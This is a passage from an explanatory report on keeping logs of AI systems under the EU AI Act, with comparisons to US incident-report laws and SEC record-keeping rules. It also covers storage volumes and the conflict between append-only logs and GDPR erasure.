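The European Commission's *Article 12* leaves the choice of events to log fairly open. The log must include events that help identify risks or substantial changes to the system, monitor it after it goes on sale, and let deployers monitor its operation. Only remote biometric identification systems, such as those that pick faces out of a crowd, have a minimum list. They must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

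Article 12 requires neither an append-only log nor cryptographic protection such as a hash chain, signature or anchor. An ordinary database could therefore satisfy its wording, although an operator may need stronger protection for other reasons, such as the Act's separate cybersecurity rules or the prospect of a dispute.

The company's chat about bills is probably not high-risk. Annex III covers safety components in the supply of electricity and gas, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, explains that a system meant only for user assistance or service efficiency has no safety function. Classification depends on use, so another application behind the same gateway could be high-risk. If the personnel department used the gateway to rank employees for promotion, the company would have to log that system under the Act. Including an application identifier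 in every trace would let the company set a different retention period for each application.

### When the duties begin

The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date when the high-risk duties begin for Annex III systems. The original date was 2 August 2026, which many web pages still give. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the EU signed the regulation on 8 July 2026 and published it on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

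The rules for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms in its *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. For AI in products covered by EU safety law, they apply from 2 August 2028. The promotion system would therefore come under the logging rules eight months before the insulin system. The European Union attributes the delay partly to late technical standards and partly to member states that were slow to set up their supervision.

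### How long is six months?

Providers and deployers must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months. Both articles, as AESIA quotes them, cover logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control" and allow EU or national law, in particular the law on personal data, to set a different period. Banks and other financial institutions subject to their own record-keeping rules keep the logs as part of the records those rules require.

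The qualification about control matters when a vendor runs the gateway. If the vendor holds the only copy of the logs and deletes it after 30 days, the deployer may have complied with Article 26 and still have no logs to investigate. A contract can prevent this by giving the deployer its own copy.

Six months may also be too short for the harm to come to light. A person turned down for promotion in January might learn only in September that others with the same record had succeeded. Where the possible harm is irreversible, CEN's draft European standard *prEN 18229-1* would require providers to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its source.

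When an agent saves part of a conversation to its long-term memory, Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping the original conversation for as long as the memory exists. If the operator deleted the conversation after six months, an investigator who found a false memory in use in month nine would have no way to trace it.

### Standards that are not yet final

Companies would normally look to technical standards for the details that Article 12 omits, and two are in preparation. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging for AI systems, and prEN 18229-1 is its European counterpart, from the standards body CEN. If the EU cites the finished European standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it will be presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

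Neither standard was finished in June 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that the international standard had just become a final draft and that the European one had reached enquiry, the stage at which national bodies comment. The Serbian standards institute's *naSRPS EN 18229-1:2026* (ISS, 2026) gives 27 July 2026 as the end of that stage, and CEN plans publication for 30 May 2027. The entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* also lists the international text as a final draft, but the entry is undated, so an operator should check for a published version before relying on the draft.

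CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), which reproduces the November 2025 draft of the international standard, requires each organisation to identify its own needs for integrity and confidentiality. It also requires documentation of how long the organisation keeps logs, how accurate the timestamps are and how the system reacts when the log's memory is full. An operator would therefore have to write down whether its gateway fails open or closed when logging fails.

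The European draft's definition of an event includes an expected change that does not occur. Under that definition, when an output guard starts but never returns a verdict, the missing verdict is an event that an operator could log with a closing record. Both texts may change before publication.

### Access to logs in Europe and the United States

In addition to the duty to keep logs, Article 21 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to give an authority access to the automatic logs under their control when it makes a reasoned request.

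Recent US state laws on *frontier AI*, the most capable general models, rely on incident reports instead of logs. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The report must give the date, why the event qualifies, a short description in plain words and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model, but it doesn't have to include logs. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires incident reports, within 72 hours.

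An authority that receives only a summary can't check it against the records unless it obtains them by other legal means, such as a court order, and by then the developer may have deleted them. These laws apply to companies that develop frontier models, so they would not cover the energy company, which only uses one.

US financial regulation offers an older and stricter model. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers to keep many of their business records for three or six years. The rule long required write-once storage for electronic records. In 2022 the SEC added the option of ordinary storage, provided the system keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail of every change and deletion, including who made it where applicable. The trail must make it possible to recreate the original record.

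A hash chain alone doesn't meet this requirement, because it can't restore an altered record. A gateway that adds corrections without changing the original record would come closer to the SEC's alternative if it also kept enough copies. The rule is a useful model because it specifies a result that an examiner can test and leaves the choice of technology to the broker.

### How much there is to store

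The cost of long retention depends mostly on what the operator stores with each event. Shah and Kathrotia give an illustration for AI agents, which take many more steps than a chat. At 512 bytes an event, a run with 1,000 events produces about half a megabyte:

```
512 bytes × 1,000 events             = 0.512 megabytes a run
0.512 megabytes × 1,000,000 runs     = 0.512 terabytes a day
0.512 terabytes × 183 days           = about 94 terabytes
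```

An operator with a million such runs a day would therefore need over 90 terabytes for six months of logs, not counting payloads and backup copies. The large gateway in the earlier examples, which handles 200 requests a second and writes nine records for each, would need about 15 terabytes for the same period.

Payloads can be far larger when agents operate a computer through its screen, because they take screenshots. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that archiving the screenshots from a run of this length takes hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes. At 200 megabytes a run, a million runs a day would fill about 37,000 terabytes in six months. Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing only the relevant part of each image or the changes between images, which also reduces the personal data stored.

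Operators eventually have to delete old records, but an append-only log doesn't allow deletions. The operator can divide the log into monthly files and delete a whole file when its retention period ends. Before doing so, it should save the file's last digest, which the next month's first record depends on, and add a record of who approved the deletion. An investigator can then distinguish an expired month from a missing one.

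### Personal data in a log that nobody may edit

A customer may want the company to erase her data before the next monthly deletion. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to erasure in many circumstances and limits how long a company may keep personal data. A customer's question about her bill contains personal data, and the draft answer may contain someone else's. A system built to recreate any deleted record, as the SEC's rule permits, would worsen the conflict between keeping records and erasing them.

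If the log holds only a digest of each text and the text itself is in the separate payload store, the company can delete the text without breaking the chain. The investigator still has the verdict but can no longer read the draft or run the guard on it again. If the customer saved a copy of the answer, the investigator can confirm that it is genuine by computing its digest and comparing it with the one in the log.

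The same property makes a plain digest a weak form of erasure. Suppose the log contains the digest of the account number 4471-902. There are only ten million seven-digit numbers, so a computer that tries a million a second will find the right one within ten seconds. Long messages are harder to guess, but many follow a standard wording. For fixed identifiers, Shah and Kathrotia recommend keyed digests, which nobody can check a guess against without a secret key. Destroying that key stops outsiders from finding the number by guessing, but it also stops investigators from confirming a copy.

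Another method is to encrypt each payload and destroy its key when the company has to erase the text. This makes every copy unreadable at once, including backups the company can't easily edit, as long as no backup of the key survives. However, a fault in the key store could also destroy evidence by making thousands of payloads unreadable.

The choice of keys affects what the company can erase. With one key per customer, destroying the key erases all of that customer's conversations, including any that an investigator still needs. It doesn't erase her data from other customers' conversations. Draft p3 contains a second customer's address but is encrypted under the key of the customer who asked the question, so if the second customer requests erasure, destroying her key leaves her address readable. One key per request avoids this, but the company must then find every payload that mentions her.

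*Redaction* removes personal details before the gateway stores the text. Ojewale and colleagues favour it, along with recording facts about a message instead of the message itself. Redaction leaves less to leak or erase, but it can remove the detail that explains a verdict. If the stored version of p3 reads "[address]", an investigator can't tell whether the address belonged to the customer or to a stranger. Consistent labels, such as "[address A]" for the customer's and "[address B]" for any other, would preserve that difference. Rerunning the guard on the redacted text would still provide poor evidence about the original.

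| Method | What an investigator keeps | What an investigator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the payload, keep a plain digest | The verdict, and a way to confirm a surviving copy | The text, and any rerun of the guard |
| Destroy the encryption key | The verdict and an intact chain | The text in every copy, and possibly the means to confirm a surviving one |
| Redact before storage | The verdict and most of the text | The removed details, and a reliable rerun |

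Whether any of these methods satisfies the law is unsettled. The GDPR doesn't define erasure, so it's unclear whether unreadable text still counts as data the company holds. Encryption that is secure today may also fail while copies of the text still exist.

The records that remain may be personal data too. Request 7f3a has no name in the log, but the chat application may have a list that connects the number to a customer. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that data with names replaced by codes are not necessarily personal data for everyone who holds them. If the energy company has such a list, it would probably have to treat its log as personal data, while an auditor who received only a digest might not.

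The right to erasure also has exceptions, including one for data that a company needs for legal claims. If the customer whose address appeared in p3 asks the company to erase it while another customer is suing over the same incident, the company may have grounds to keep the draft until the case ends. It should then let only that case's investigators read the draft, record the reason for the delay, and destroy the key when the exception no longer applies.
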